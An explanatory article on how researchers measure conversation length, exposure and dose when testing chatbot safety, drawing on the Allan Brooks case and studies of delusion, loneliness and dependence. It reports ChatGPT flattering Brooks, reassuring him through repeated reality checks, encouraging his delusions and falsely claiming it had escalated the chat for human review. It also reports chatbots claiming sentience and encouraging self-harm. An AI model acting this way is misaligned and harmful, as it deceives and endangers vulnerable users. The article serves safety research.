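# Conversation length as a measure of exposure in chatbot safety testing

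## Why the length of a conversation matters to safety testing

Chatbot safety testing checks how a conversational AI system responds to messages that could lead to harm, such as a request for help with a weapon or a remark about suicide. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text they receive. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers all test them. In most of these tests, the chatbot receives one message and gives one reply, which a person or another model grades.

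Many people talk to chatbots for hours, or come back every evening for months. Several of the worst reported harms, including delusions and suicides, followed this kind of use. To study it, researchers need to measure how much conversation took place. The smallest unit is the turn, which is one user message and the chatbot's reply. A session is one continuous period of use and may contain one or more conversations. Exposure means the amount of contact, whether researchers count it in turns, minutes, sessions or days.

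### How a chatbot uses the earlier conversation

A language model keeps no running memory of a chat. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells software developers that each request to a model is "independent and stateless", so the software around the model has to resend the earlier messages every time. When a user sends a tenth message, the model receives the first nine messages, its own nine replies and the new message as one long text, and it generates a reply to the whole. The text grows with each turn, but the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) stay as they were after training. If the hundredth reply is more flattering or less careful than the first, the cause is the accumulated text, apart from some randomness in the choice of words. This shift in a chatbot's behaviour over a conversation is called drift.

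A model can refer to only a limited amount of text when it generates a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, calls this text the context window and counts the reply itself as part of it. Companies measure the window in tokens, short chunks of text; OpenAI puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's largest window is 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Even when the text fits in the window, accuracy and recall fall as it grows, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot".

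When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the software has to shorten the input, for example by dropping the oldest messages or replacing them with a summary. If a user mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, the model's input may no longer include that remark by Friday. Some chatbots also have persistent memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, so a conversation that looks new to the user may begin with material from an old one.

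### What a single-reply test measures

A single-reply test measures how a model responds to a message with no prior conversation. Such tests are inexpensive, anyone can repeat them, and every model gets the same questions. Evaluators can usually identify toxic language or a factual error from one reply.

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of harm that a test of single replies can miss. Harm can be "compositional", when each reply looks benign but the repetition does damage. For example, four hundred compliments on a business idea may persuade someone to remortgage a house, even though each compliment is ordinary politeness. Harm can also be "emergent", when the behaviour appears only after several turns, so a test of the opening reply cannot detect it. The reviews cited in the paper found that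 most safety evaluations grade individual replies, and that the longer ones tend to assume a malicious user who is trying to break the model. Tests built on that assumption do not represent lonely or excitable users who have no such intention.

Longer tests still have limits. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on mental health safety, objects to grading end points at all, because a score for the final reply misses where the trouble started. It compares the practice to an alcohol programme that enrols only people who already have jaundice. Ibrahim and colleagues add that grading a transcript of any length shows what the model did but not how it affected the reader. A grader can correctly label a reply manipulative without learning whether it changed anyone's mind.

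Conversation length matters partly because a good opening reply is not always a reliable sign of good replies later. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found this to be the case for open models under persistent pressure.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT, May 2025

The best-documented case of a long conversation going wrong is Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, that it could defeat the encryption protecting the world's payments, and that he had to warn the authorities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the transcript with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). It ran to over a million words. ChatGPT's replies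 had encouraged Brooks to think that the world's fate was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he could not die.

When Brooks finally saw through this and wanted to alert OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it had escalated the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this.

The New York Times had already analysed the same chats, in an investigation that DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Its reporters counted 300 hours of conversation and more than 5,000 exchanges over 21 days, or about 14 hours and 240 exchanges a day. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote a million. He had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

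The delusion broke when Brooks described the theory in a new conversation with Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%. In a small experiment, the reporters gave excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and had each model write the next reply. Both models continued the fantasy, no matter where in the conversation they took over.

Gemini passed when Brooks asked it a question that resembled a single-reply test, but the same company's model failed when it received the story in instalments. Each excerpt contained fewer than 20 messages, so fewer than ten turns. A short stretch of the wrong history was therefore enough to produce a bad reply, without the full three weeks. This counts against the simple view that the number of turns causes the failure, but it leaves open whether the content of those turns fully explains it. The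 comparison is suggestive but loose, because Brooks wrote to Gemini as a doubter looking for an outside opinion, while the excerpts showed him already convinced.

Another difficulty is that a long conversation can exceed what the model can process at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o*, a specification page, lists a context window of 128,000 tokens for the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT. That is about 96,000 words, less than a tenth of what Brooks and the chatbot wrote. After the first few days, a model with that window could have processed only part of the conversation at once, but Brooks had lived through all of it, so the conversation was much longer for him than for the model.

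ChatGPT's replies also deteriorated faster than Brooks did. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, placed the turning point early, when ChatGPT called a sceptical remark about mathematics "incredibly insightful" and its tone began to change from straightforward to flattering. By midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, it was assuring Brooks that he was "not even remotely crazy". Over the following weeks, Brooks skipped meals, slept less, and neglected his work.

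Clinicians disagree about how ill Brooks became. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist who began treating him in July thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional. The psychiatrist also thought his cannabis use was significant, because cannabis can cause psychosis, but Brooks disagreed. This illustrates the problem of confounding, in which a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome and so distorts the link between them. If cannabis kept Brooks up talking and also weakened his grip on reality, the hours of chat would look more harmful than they were, but one case can't show whether that happened.

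Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, in a group of lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for mental health crises and deaths (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI responded to Adler's analysis by saying that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its handling of distress (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

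### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and can be less reliable in long ones: "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention an intention to die, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

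OpenAI's disclosure that its safeguards weakened in long conversations is good evidence that the problem existed, since the company had more conversations to examine than anyone else and no commercial reason to volunteer the finding. But the disclosure doesn't show how large the problem was, because OpenAI did not state how many messages count as long, how often the safeguards failed, or whether the decline was gradual or sudden. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has since reported over 95% reliability in longer conversations, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains.

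Not every system gets worse in longer conversations. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a safety system for mental health conversations whose performance was not statistically significantly worse at 11 to 18 turns than at 10 or fewer. This doesn't prove that performance held steady, and Brooks would have got through 18 turns in about an hour. Still, drift is something to measure in each system rather than assume in every long conversation.

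### Worse replies and worse-off people

Discussions of long chats often conflate the claim that a chatbot's replies get worse as a conversation grows with the claim that people are worse off after more use. Brooks's story contains both, so it is of little help in telling them apart.

A chatbot's behavior can get worse over a long conversation without harming the user. For example, a translator might work through a novel with a chatbot in one sitting of 300 turns. By the end, the chatbot praises every sentence she writes and would answer a dangerous question that it would have refused at the start. She comes to no harm because she ignores the praise and never asks such a question.

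Now suppose a widower opens a fresh conversation every night for six months, with persistent memory switched off. He never goes beyond ten turns, and the replies on the last night are as kind and careful as on the first. During those months he stops ringing his daughter and begins to sleep badly. There is no drift for a tester to find, and he is worse off. (Whether the chatbot made him so is yet another matter. Perhaps he was withdrawing already and talked to it for that reason, which would be reverse causation: the outcome driving the exposure.)

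The two claims also call for different experiments. To test the chatbot without putting anyone at risk, researchers can have a second language model, called a simulated user, play the human side of the conversation. They can repeat a 300-turn conversation a thousand times this way, but a simulated user has no sleep or family relationships to disrupt, so it cannot show what the conversation does to a person. To learn that, they have to study people, comparing those who use a chatbot more with similar people who use it less. OpenAI's statement about safeguards concerns only the chatbot's replies.

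### Exposure, dose and the curve

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have long dealt with harms that build up, such as those from smoking. Doctors often record a patient's smoking in pack-years, the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by the number of years, so a pack a day for 20 years and two packs a day for ten both come to 20 pack-years. The rate of lung cancer rises steadily with the amount smoked, which was one reason researchers concluded that cigarettes cause the disease. A graph of this relationship, with the amount of exposure on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical, is called an exposure-response curve.

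Dose is a narrower idea. Two people can smoke the same number of cigarettes and take in different amounts of tar, because one inhales more deeply or buys a stronger brand. Likewise two people can each spend 200 turns with a chatbot and receive very different treatment. Take sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts warrant. If 10% of one person's replies are sycophantic and 85% of the other's, the first has received 20 such replies and the second 170. How strongly a behaviour appears in the replies is its intensity, and dose combines exposure with intensity. In the simplest version,

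dose = number of turns × share of replies that show the behaviour.

A dose-response curve plots response against dose or intensity rather than mere contact. By that measure, Brooks received a very large dose of agreement. Adler ran automated classifiers over ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of them, according to Futurism. If that rate held across all 5,000 exchanges, Brooks received more than 4,000 such replies.

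The comparison with smoking has two weaknesses that affect how useful it is. Cigarettes in a packet are much alike, but a chatbot's later replies depend on its earlier ones, so the intensity of exposure can change as a conversation gets longer. Smoking also does no good at any dose, whereas some chatbot conversations help people. A curve of harm against conversation length might fall before it rises, or stay flat for most users and rise steeply for a few.

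The content of a conversation can also affect its length. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who reported psychological harm. Declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues allow that such messages could prolong conversations or result from their length. Because every user had reported harm, the logs cannot show how often equally long conversations end well.

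Turns and minutes are attractive measures because any company can log them and a rule can refer to them. ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks in very long sessions when OpenAI published its August statement. To be as useful as pack-years are for smoking, such a measure would have to predict harm even after researchers accounted for what the conversations contained and who was having them. The question is whether turns, minutes or days of use can meet that standard, both for the chatbot's replies and for the people who read them, and what kind of test would show it.

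## Choosing a unit: turns, minutes, days or behaviour received

A turn takes much longer in some conversations than in others. In *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), an experiment with mental health chatbots, participants averaged about 13 short messages in nine minutes, or one every 41 seconds. Allan Brooks and ChatGPT averaged more than three and a half minutes per exchange. At those rates, a limit of 100 turns would have stopped the participants after little more than an hour and Brooks after about six hours.

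Researchers who study other digital health tools have the same difficulty. *User experience and real-world implementation of a peer-integrated digital health intervention* notes that engagement can mean how long someone uses a system overall, how often they use it or how long each visit lasts, and that it is still unclear which of these best predicts the outcome. For chatbots, there are at least six possible measures.

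| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | How often user and chatbot have replied to each other | Length of the messages and the time between them | Do replies change as a conversation grows? |
| Tokens | Volume of text | Whether anyone read it | Do replies change as the context window fills? |
| Minutes per session | Time taken from sleep, work or company | What the conversation was about | Do long sittings do harm? |
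| Sessions | How often someone comes back | How long they stay | Is use becoming a habit? |
| Days of use | How long the chatbot has been part of someone's life | How much they use it each day | Does harm develop over weeks or months? |
| Messages showing a behaviour | How much flattery, for example, the person received | How serious each message was | Does more of that behaviour lead to more harm? |

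### Complications in counting

Turns work for testing the chatbot itself, but a turn can be a single word or a long uploaded document. Counting tokens captures this difference and shows how much of the text each side supplied. Brooks wrote about 18 words per exchange and ChatGPT about 200, so most of the text the model processed was its own earlier output.

Counting turns within one conversation can also hide how much someone talks to a chatbot overall. The 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues analysed all reported psychological harm, and they had 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 each. The median conversation was only 14 messages (seven turns) long, while a few very long ones raised the mean to 82 messages (41 turns).

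Researchers who count sessions have to decide how long a break ends one. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of web traffic, started a new session when a household reopened the same ChatGPT conversation after more than an hour. Using 30 minutes or five hours instead made little difference to its result about how often ChatGPT sent people to other websites. Sleep research might need another rule, because someone who spends one long evening talking to a chatbot in five new chats has five sessions under this definition.

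Case reports often need two units: months to describe how long a person was exposed, and hours to describe how heavily. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) drew on 185 reports, in which the median length of use was 12 months. It counted use as intensive if it filled most waking hours or included sessions that lasted eight hours or ran overnight.

Counting behaviours comes closest to measuring what a person received, but it requires classifying every message. Moore and colleagues drew up 28 categories, had a language model apply them to the logs and checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. Agreement between the model and the human majority was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.61 that the human raters reached among themselves. For rare behaviours, the errors can be large. The model flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts,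 but two researchers who read them all confirmed 82, so the unchecked count would have been 62% too high.

The measured dose also depends on how a behaviour is defined. Moore and colleagues' sycophancy category includes replies that restate what the user has just said, which made up 36% of the chatbots' messages. Counsellors do this too, so another researcher might exclude such replies and would then measure a much smaller dose of sycophancy in the same transcripts.

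### Minutes and messages in a goal-setting trial

One trial recorded both minutes and messages, and the two measures gave different results. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 working adults to set goals with an AI career coach, with a written questionnaire or with no help. Two weeks later, people who had used the coach reported more progress than those without help (3.45 versus 3.02 on a seven-point scale).

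The researchers then checked whether longer conversations were associated with better results among the 107 people analysed in the chatbot arm. These conversations averaged 21.9 minutes and 48.9 messages (about 24 turns, if the count includes both sides). People who talked for more minutes tended to feel more accountable to the system for their goals (r = .22, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who exchanged more messages tended to set more specific goals (r = .24) but felt no more accountable (r = .02). Progress towards the goals had little correlation with either minutes (r = .09) or messages (r = .01).

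The data are too thin to conclude that time builds a sense of obligation while back-and-forth makes the wording of a goal more specific. With 107 people, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of .22 runs from about .03 to .39. Minutes also had a correlation of .14 with goal specificity, and its interval, from −.05 to .32, overlaps most of the first. Schimpf and colleagues tested six correlations in this exploratory check, and neither of the two positive results would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Participants also chose how long to talk, so the more conscientious may simply have stayed longer.

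Still, a team that had logged only minutes would have reported a different finding from one that had logged only messages. The trial also shows that a chatbot can have an effect that doesn't grow with conversation length, at least across single sessions of around 20 minutes.

### Adding up exposure over time

To study harm that builds over weeks, researchers need to combine sessions. The simplest way is to work out the dose from each session and add the results:

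cumulative exposure = a₁i₁ + a₂i₂ + … + aₙiₙ

Here a is the amount of contact in a session, in turns or minutes, i is the intensity, and n is the number of sessions. Epidemiologists call this total "cumulative exposure". Setting every i to 1 gives a plain total of turns or minutes.

A sum like this treats a session last year as equal to one last night. As Kelly, Salter and Pratt (2023), in *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology*, explain, it assumes that all past exposure has the same effect on present risk, even after the exposure has stopped. The remedy is to give each session a weight, w, that depends on how long ago it took place:

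weighted cumulative exposure = w₁a₁i₁ + w₂a₂i₂ + … + wₙaₙiₙ

*Time-varying associations between an exposure history and a subsequent health outcome* uses a sum of the same form for health exposures measured each year.

Two invented users, Ana and Ben, each spend 600 minutes with the same chatbot at one turn a minute. Ana talks for 200 minutes on each of three consecutive nights, and Ben talks for ten minutes a day for sixty days. They start on the same day and open a new conversation for each session. The example assumes that 10% of the chatbot's first 50 replies in a conversation are flattering, that 50% of later replies are, and that a session's weight halves with every week that passes. The token figures assume 220 words per turn, about the average in Brooks's conversation.

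| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Total minutes | 600 | 600 |
| Total turns | 600 | 600 |
| Sessions | 3 | 60 |
| Days of use | 3 | 60 |
| Minutes per session | 200 | 10 |
| Tokens in the conversation by the end of a session | 59,000 | 2,900 |
| Flattering replies received | 240 | 60 |
| Recency-weighted minutes on the last day of use | 545 | 106 |
| Recency-weighted minutes on day 60 | 2 | 106 |

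Ana and Ben have the same total minutes and total turns, but the other measures differ on which of them had more exposure. Ben had more sessions, spread over more days, which would matter if the harm were gradual withdrawal from his family. Ana had far longer sessions and four times as many flattering replies. That second gap comes entirely from the assumption that the chatbot drifts after 50 turns. If Ben had used a single conversation for all sixty days, he would have received 280 flattering replies, more than Ana. The recency-weighted figures also depend on the date of measurement. Ana's is five times Ben's when each has just finished, but hers has almost vanished by day 60.

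Smoking researchers have already had this problem of equal totals with pack-years, which are packs per day multiplied by years of smoking. According to Peto (2012), in *That the effects of smoking should be measured in pack-years*, the excess risk of lung cancer is roughly proportional to cigarettes per day multiplied by the fourth power of the years of smoking. By that formula, half a pack a day for 40 years carries 64 times the excess risk of two packs a day for ten years, even though both come to 20 pack-years. Peto calls using pack-years in analyses of lung cancer risk a serious error and wants researchers to enter daily amount and duration separately. *Risk of lung cancer in relation to various metrics of smoking history*, however, describes pack-years as simple and adequate for some purposes.

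Chatbot use could do more harm packed into a few days than spread over months, the reverse of smoking. Three nights of lost sleep, for example, might do more damage than two months of short chats. The review *Dose-response relationship in digital psychological therapies for people with psychosis* recommends varying how often sessions take place while keeping their total number the same. A similar chatbot study could keep total minutes the same and compare a few long nights with months of short chats.

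The one-week half-life in the example is invented as well. In drug research, some teams fix the weights in advance, for instance from how quickly the body clears the drug, and others estimate them from the data. Kelly and colleagues found 11 studies that compared estimated weights with conventional measures. The weighted model fitted better in ten and equally well in one. Both studies that had fixed the weights in advance did worse than conventional models. (The method's developers had co-written about half of the studies that estimated weights, so the record may flatter it a little.)

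The right weights also depend on the harm. Glucocorticoids are steroid drugs that many people with rheumatoid arthritis take. In *Risk of Incident Diabetes Mellitus*, doses from the last few weeks had the greatest effect on the risk of diabetes, and those from more than five months earlier had almost none. A study in Kelly and colleagues' review found that doses from up to two and a half years earlier still affected the risk of serious infection. The effects of chatbot use are therefore unlikely to share one half-life. The effect of a late night might fade within days, while that of a broken friendship could last for years. Estimated weights become unstable when the link between exposure and outcome is weak, so early chatbot studies would do better to report the unweighted total alongside results for several half-lives.

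### Logged and self-reported use

These calculations need a record of use, but many studies ask people to estimate their use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) measures daily chatbot time with a six-point scale whose top option is "more than 3 hours". Brooks, at 14 hours a day, would have given the same answer as someone who averaged 3.5 hours.

People are poor at estimating their own digital media use. In *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged use, mostly of phones and social media, and found an average correlation of 0.38. In a related analysis of 49 comparisons, the average self-report came within 5% of the logged average in only three, and the rest were evenly split between too high and too low. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports by adding or subtracting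 a standard amount. Errors can go in both directions even for one service. In *The Conceptual and Methodological Mayhem of “Screen Time”*, Kaye, Orben and colleagues (2020) describe evidence that people overestimate their time on Facebook and underestimate their number of visits.

There is less evidence on chatbots. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025) compared survey answers from 24 people with chat histories from a separate group of 24. Minutes per session were similar in the two groups, which is only mildly reassuring because two groups can have similar averages even if every individual estimate is wrong. The survey group mostly described writing paragraph-length prompts, but the chat histories contained many more one-line messages.

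People also misjudge what they use chatbots for. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants described their use and then donated their chat logs, and only 12 of 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. They tended to underestimate how often they asked subjective personal questions. If people have trouble recalling their main use, they are unlikely to remember how many flattering replies they received, so measuring dose will require transcripts.

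Errors in reported use can distort the slope of an exposure-response curve. Suppose that each extra hour a day truly raises a loneliness score by one point, and that people's reports equal their true hours plus random error. The fitted slope will then be

observed slope = true slope × (variance of true use ÷ variance of reported use).

Random error makes reported use vary more than true use, so the fraction is below 1 and the line is too flat. Under these assumptions, the fraction equals the square of the correlation between reported and true use. If the logs in Parry and colleagues' review were perfectly accurate, the fraction would be 0.38², or about 0.14. An effect of one point per hour would then look like 0.14 points per hour, and researchers might dismiss it as negligible.

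Errors that are not random can make the slope steeper instead. If everyone reported half their true hours, the slope would double, because the same rise in loneliness would correspond to half as many reported hours. If lonely people overestimated their use more than others did, a slope could appear even with no real effect.

Something similar may happen with teenagers' screen time. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared 495 adolescents' self-reports with tracking data from their phones. Both measures were related to externalizing symptoms, such as aggression and rule-breaking. Only the adolescents' estimates for the past year were related to internalizing symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood. The tracking app did not cover that year, which may explain part of the difference. But the result fits a wider pattern. *Stress and Mood Associations With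 Smartphone Use in University Students* reports that studies that log screen time typically find little or no correlation with well-being.

A company's logs omit conversations on rival services and may count time when a chat window is open but the user is away. For voice conversations, minutes are a better unit than message counts. It helps to link usage records to survey answers from the same people, as OpenAI and MIT researchers did in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

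### How far the dose analogy holds

The content of twenty turns with a chatbot depends partly on the user, whereas a 20-milligram tablet contains the same amount of a drug whoever takes it. In Moore and colleagues' logs, a chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages if the user had just done so. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The user's behaviour may therefore make the exposure more intense, and that intensity may prolong it.

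This is a serious objection to calling a bare count of turns a dose, but it is less serious if researchers also measure intensity. Epidemiologists study many exposures that people choose for themselves. Drinkers decide how much to drink, for example, and researchers can still estimate their alcohol intake. Researchers can estimate the intensity of a chatbot conversation by coding the transcript, though less precisely than a blood test measures alcohol. They can also set the intensity themselves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a trial in which researchers adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users.

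Even a perfectly coded transcript records only what the chatbot sent. Research on health promotion programmes separates "dose delivered", the amount staff provide, from "dose received", how much participants engage with it, according to *Variation in the operationalisation of dose in implementation of health promotion interventions*. A user who skims a chatbot's replies has received less than one who reads them twice and copies them into a diary, but their transcripts could be identical.

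The analogy works worst for harms that a single message can cause. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and in about 10% of these cases the chatbot went on to encourage or facilitate self-harm. A cumulative total would give these roughly seven cases, among hundreds of thousands of messages, no more weight than seven compliments. For this kind of harm, the important quantity is the chance that such a reply occurs at all, and a longer conversation matters mainly because it gives more opportunities for one.

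The dose analogy is still worth keeping for flattery, claims of sentience and other behaviours that could work by repetition, provided that researchers calculate a separate dose for each. Kaye and colleagues make a similar argument about screen time, which combines very different activities in a single number, and recommend measuring specific behaviours. Separate doses also yield testable predictions. People who received more flattery over the same number of turns should fare worse, as should people who had more turns with chatbots that flattered at the same rate. If careful studies found neither pattern, there would be little reason to call flattery a dose.

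## Choosing the harm to measure and the users to study

A dose-response curve for flattery plots an outcome against the amount of flattery. Researchers can look for that outcome in the chatbot's replies, in what the user writes, or in the user's life.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, and the chatbot unsafely replies that he is probably right. Over the next 40 turns, his messages change from "I wonder if they're listening" to "I know they are". By the end of the month, he barely sleeps and no longer leaves the house. Each of these events could happen without the others. For example, he might write "I know they are" only because he is tired of arguing.

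Developers can use simulated users to test a chatbot's replies before release, but researchers need real people to study how a person's wording changes. An hour-long experiment may be enough for that.

A user's certainty about a belief can shift within one conversation, and their sleep can suffer the same night, while isolation and dependence may take weeks or months to develop. Crises such as a suicide attempt or a psychiatric admission are so rare that they may show up only after release, when large numbers of people use the product.

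### Whether transcripts are enough

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (JMIR Mental Health, April 2026) argues that transcripts alone are insufficient for judging mental health safety. People in different mental states can use similar language. Two users might both write that they have solved the riddle of the universe, but one is calm and open to correction while the other is agitated and unwilling to reconsider. The link between disturbed language and harm is also nonlinear, so twice as many alarming messages need not mean twice the danger. Psychiatrists' highest-risk patients sometimes say the least, and a patient whose speech makes little sense may be no threat to anyone.

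The article bases this argument on clinical experience, but some data exist on a related point. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 766 people who also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. On average, loneliness came up in a larger share of conversations for people with at least moderate symptoms than for everyone else (2.2% versus 0.8%), and they had a larger share of their conversations late at night (14.2% versus 9.7%).

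These averages were a poor guide to individuals. Given one person from each group, the best language-based classifier would rank the more depressed one higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its error rates at the default setting imply that it flagged about 280 people, 95 of them correctly, and missed another 100. Another classifier might do better, since this one relied on counts of word types and the chat histories went back much further than two weeks. Still, these results are a reason not to infer someone's condition from their messages.

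Transcript tests are justified partly on ethical grounds. Nobody should ask suicidal people to talk to a chatbot that may encourage them, and Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, note that randomised trials of harm are often ethically impossible. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, instead simulated users with psychosis, depression and other conditions in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Such tests are also easy to repeat. According to *DIAL* (2025), a paper on training realistic simulated users, simulated users let developers revise a system quickly without giving real people a bad experience, but should complement human feedback rather than replace it entirely.

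The evidence needed depends on the claim. If a chatbot gives a suicidal person instructions for tying a noose, the reply is a failure whoever reads it, and a developer needs no further evidence to act. Transcripts can also show whether a new model encourages delusions less often than the old one in the same tests, but they can't show that three hours of use a day makes people lonelier. Diel and colleagues found that 18 of 29 papers on chatbots as mental health support graded replies to test prompts, and concluded that research had yet to examine whether bad replies worsen users' mental health.

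The JMIR article would keep checks on final replies for acute dangers, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. It also proposes measuring the person. After a short conversation, participants would rate how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence, how agitated they are and how much they want to continue the conversation. Researchers would then track their sleep and behaviour. To study severe outcomes, researchers would invite patients to donate transcripts and link these to admissions, medication changes and self-harm in health records. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford have planned a study that compares patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

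### Agreement between clinicians

Even when the outcome is an unsafe reply, someone has to decide what counts as unsafe, and experts don't always agree. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving serious mental health situations. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

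Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 74% would be only slightly better. If they each approved half, chance agreement would be 50%, and 74% would be a much stronger result. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the share of replies that clinicians approved, so readers can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

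Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much worse agreement with a measure that allows for this. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The measure estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies, and any value below 0.40 is poor. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed particularly widely about replies on suicide and self-harm.

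Much of the disagreement was about what a chatbot ought to do, and adding more psychiatrists wouldn't resolve that. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and so gave 92% of the replies two out of five for respecting boundaries. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

Agreement was much better in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where clinicians' ratings agreed at about 0.77, with 1 being perfect, and a language model agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The model still missed a high potential for harm in 4.5% of the comparisons with a clinician. For an exposure-response curve, the most important precaution is to have the same people or model grade every conversation. A consistently strict grader raises the whole curve, but if a strict psychiatrist grades the long conversations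 and a lenient one grades the short ones, the curve will slope upward even if the chatbot behaves the same throughout.

### Scales for loneliness, dependence and problematic use

Researchers often use questionnaires to measure changes in people's lives. The most common one for loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which appeared in 64% of the studies that *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* reviewed. Scales for chatbot dependence are much newer. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) describes several, including the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which follows psychiatric criteria for addiction, and the PUCAI-6, which adapts a scale for social media addiction. The example items below come from *Hikikomori in the Middle East* (a study of social withdrawal), *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression*, and *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026).

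| Scale | Example item | What change matters |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 20 items (scores 20–80) | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" | No clinical cut-off; roughly 7–9 points to exceed measurement error |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 3 items (scores 3–9) | Feeling left out | Studies usually call people lonely above 4 or above 6 |
| AI Dependence Scale | "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | No threshold with clinical validation |
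| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 items | "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbots" | No threshold with clinical validation |

The 7–9 points come from a standard formula for the smallest change in one person's score that is unlikely to be measurement error:

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The calculation assumes a standard deviation of 10 points and uses reliabilities of 0.89 to 0.94, the range in the study of social withdrawal. For a nine-item version with scores from 9 to 36, *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness* reports 2.7 to 2.9 points.

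A reliable change isn't necessarily an important one. *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms* gives proposed bands for the 20-item scale, in which 35–49 is moderate loneliness and 50–64 is moderately high. Someone can go from 40 to 48, a reliable change, and stay in the moderate band. Going from 49 to 50 moves a person up a band, even though a one-point difference is meaningless.

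Averages can also mislead, because a one-point rise could mean that everyone became slightly lonelier, or that one person in ten became ten points lonelier and the rest did not change. Studies should therefore report both the average and how many people got worse by a reliable amount.

A more basic problem with the dependence scales is that they can count exposure as harm. One item in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) is "I progressively spend more time with AI conversational agents". If a researcher plotted scores that included this item against hours of use, exposure would be on both axes, and the curve would slope upwards even if chatbots did no harm. Another item is about losing sleep because of excessive use, so respondents have to judge the cause themselves. It is better to measure sleep separately and design the study to test causation.

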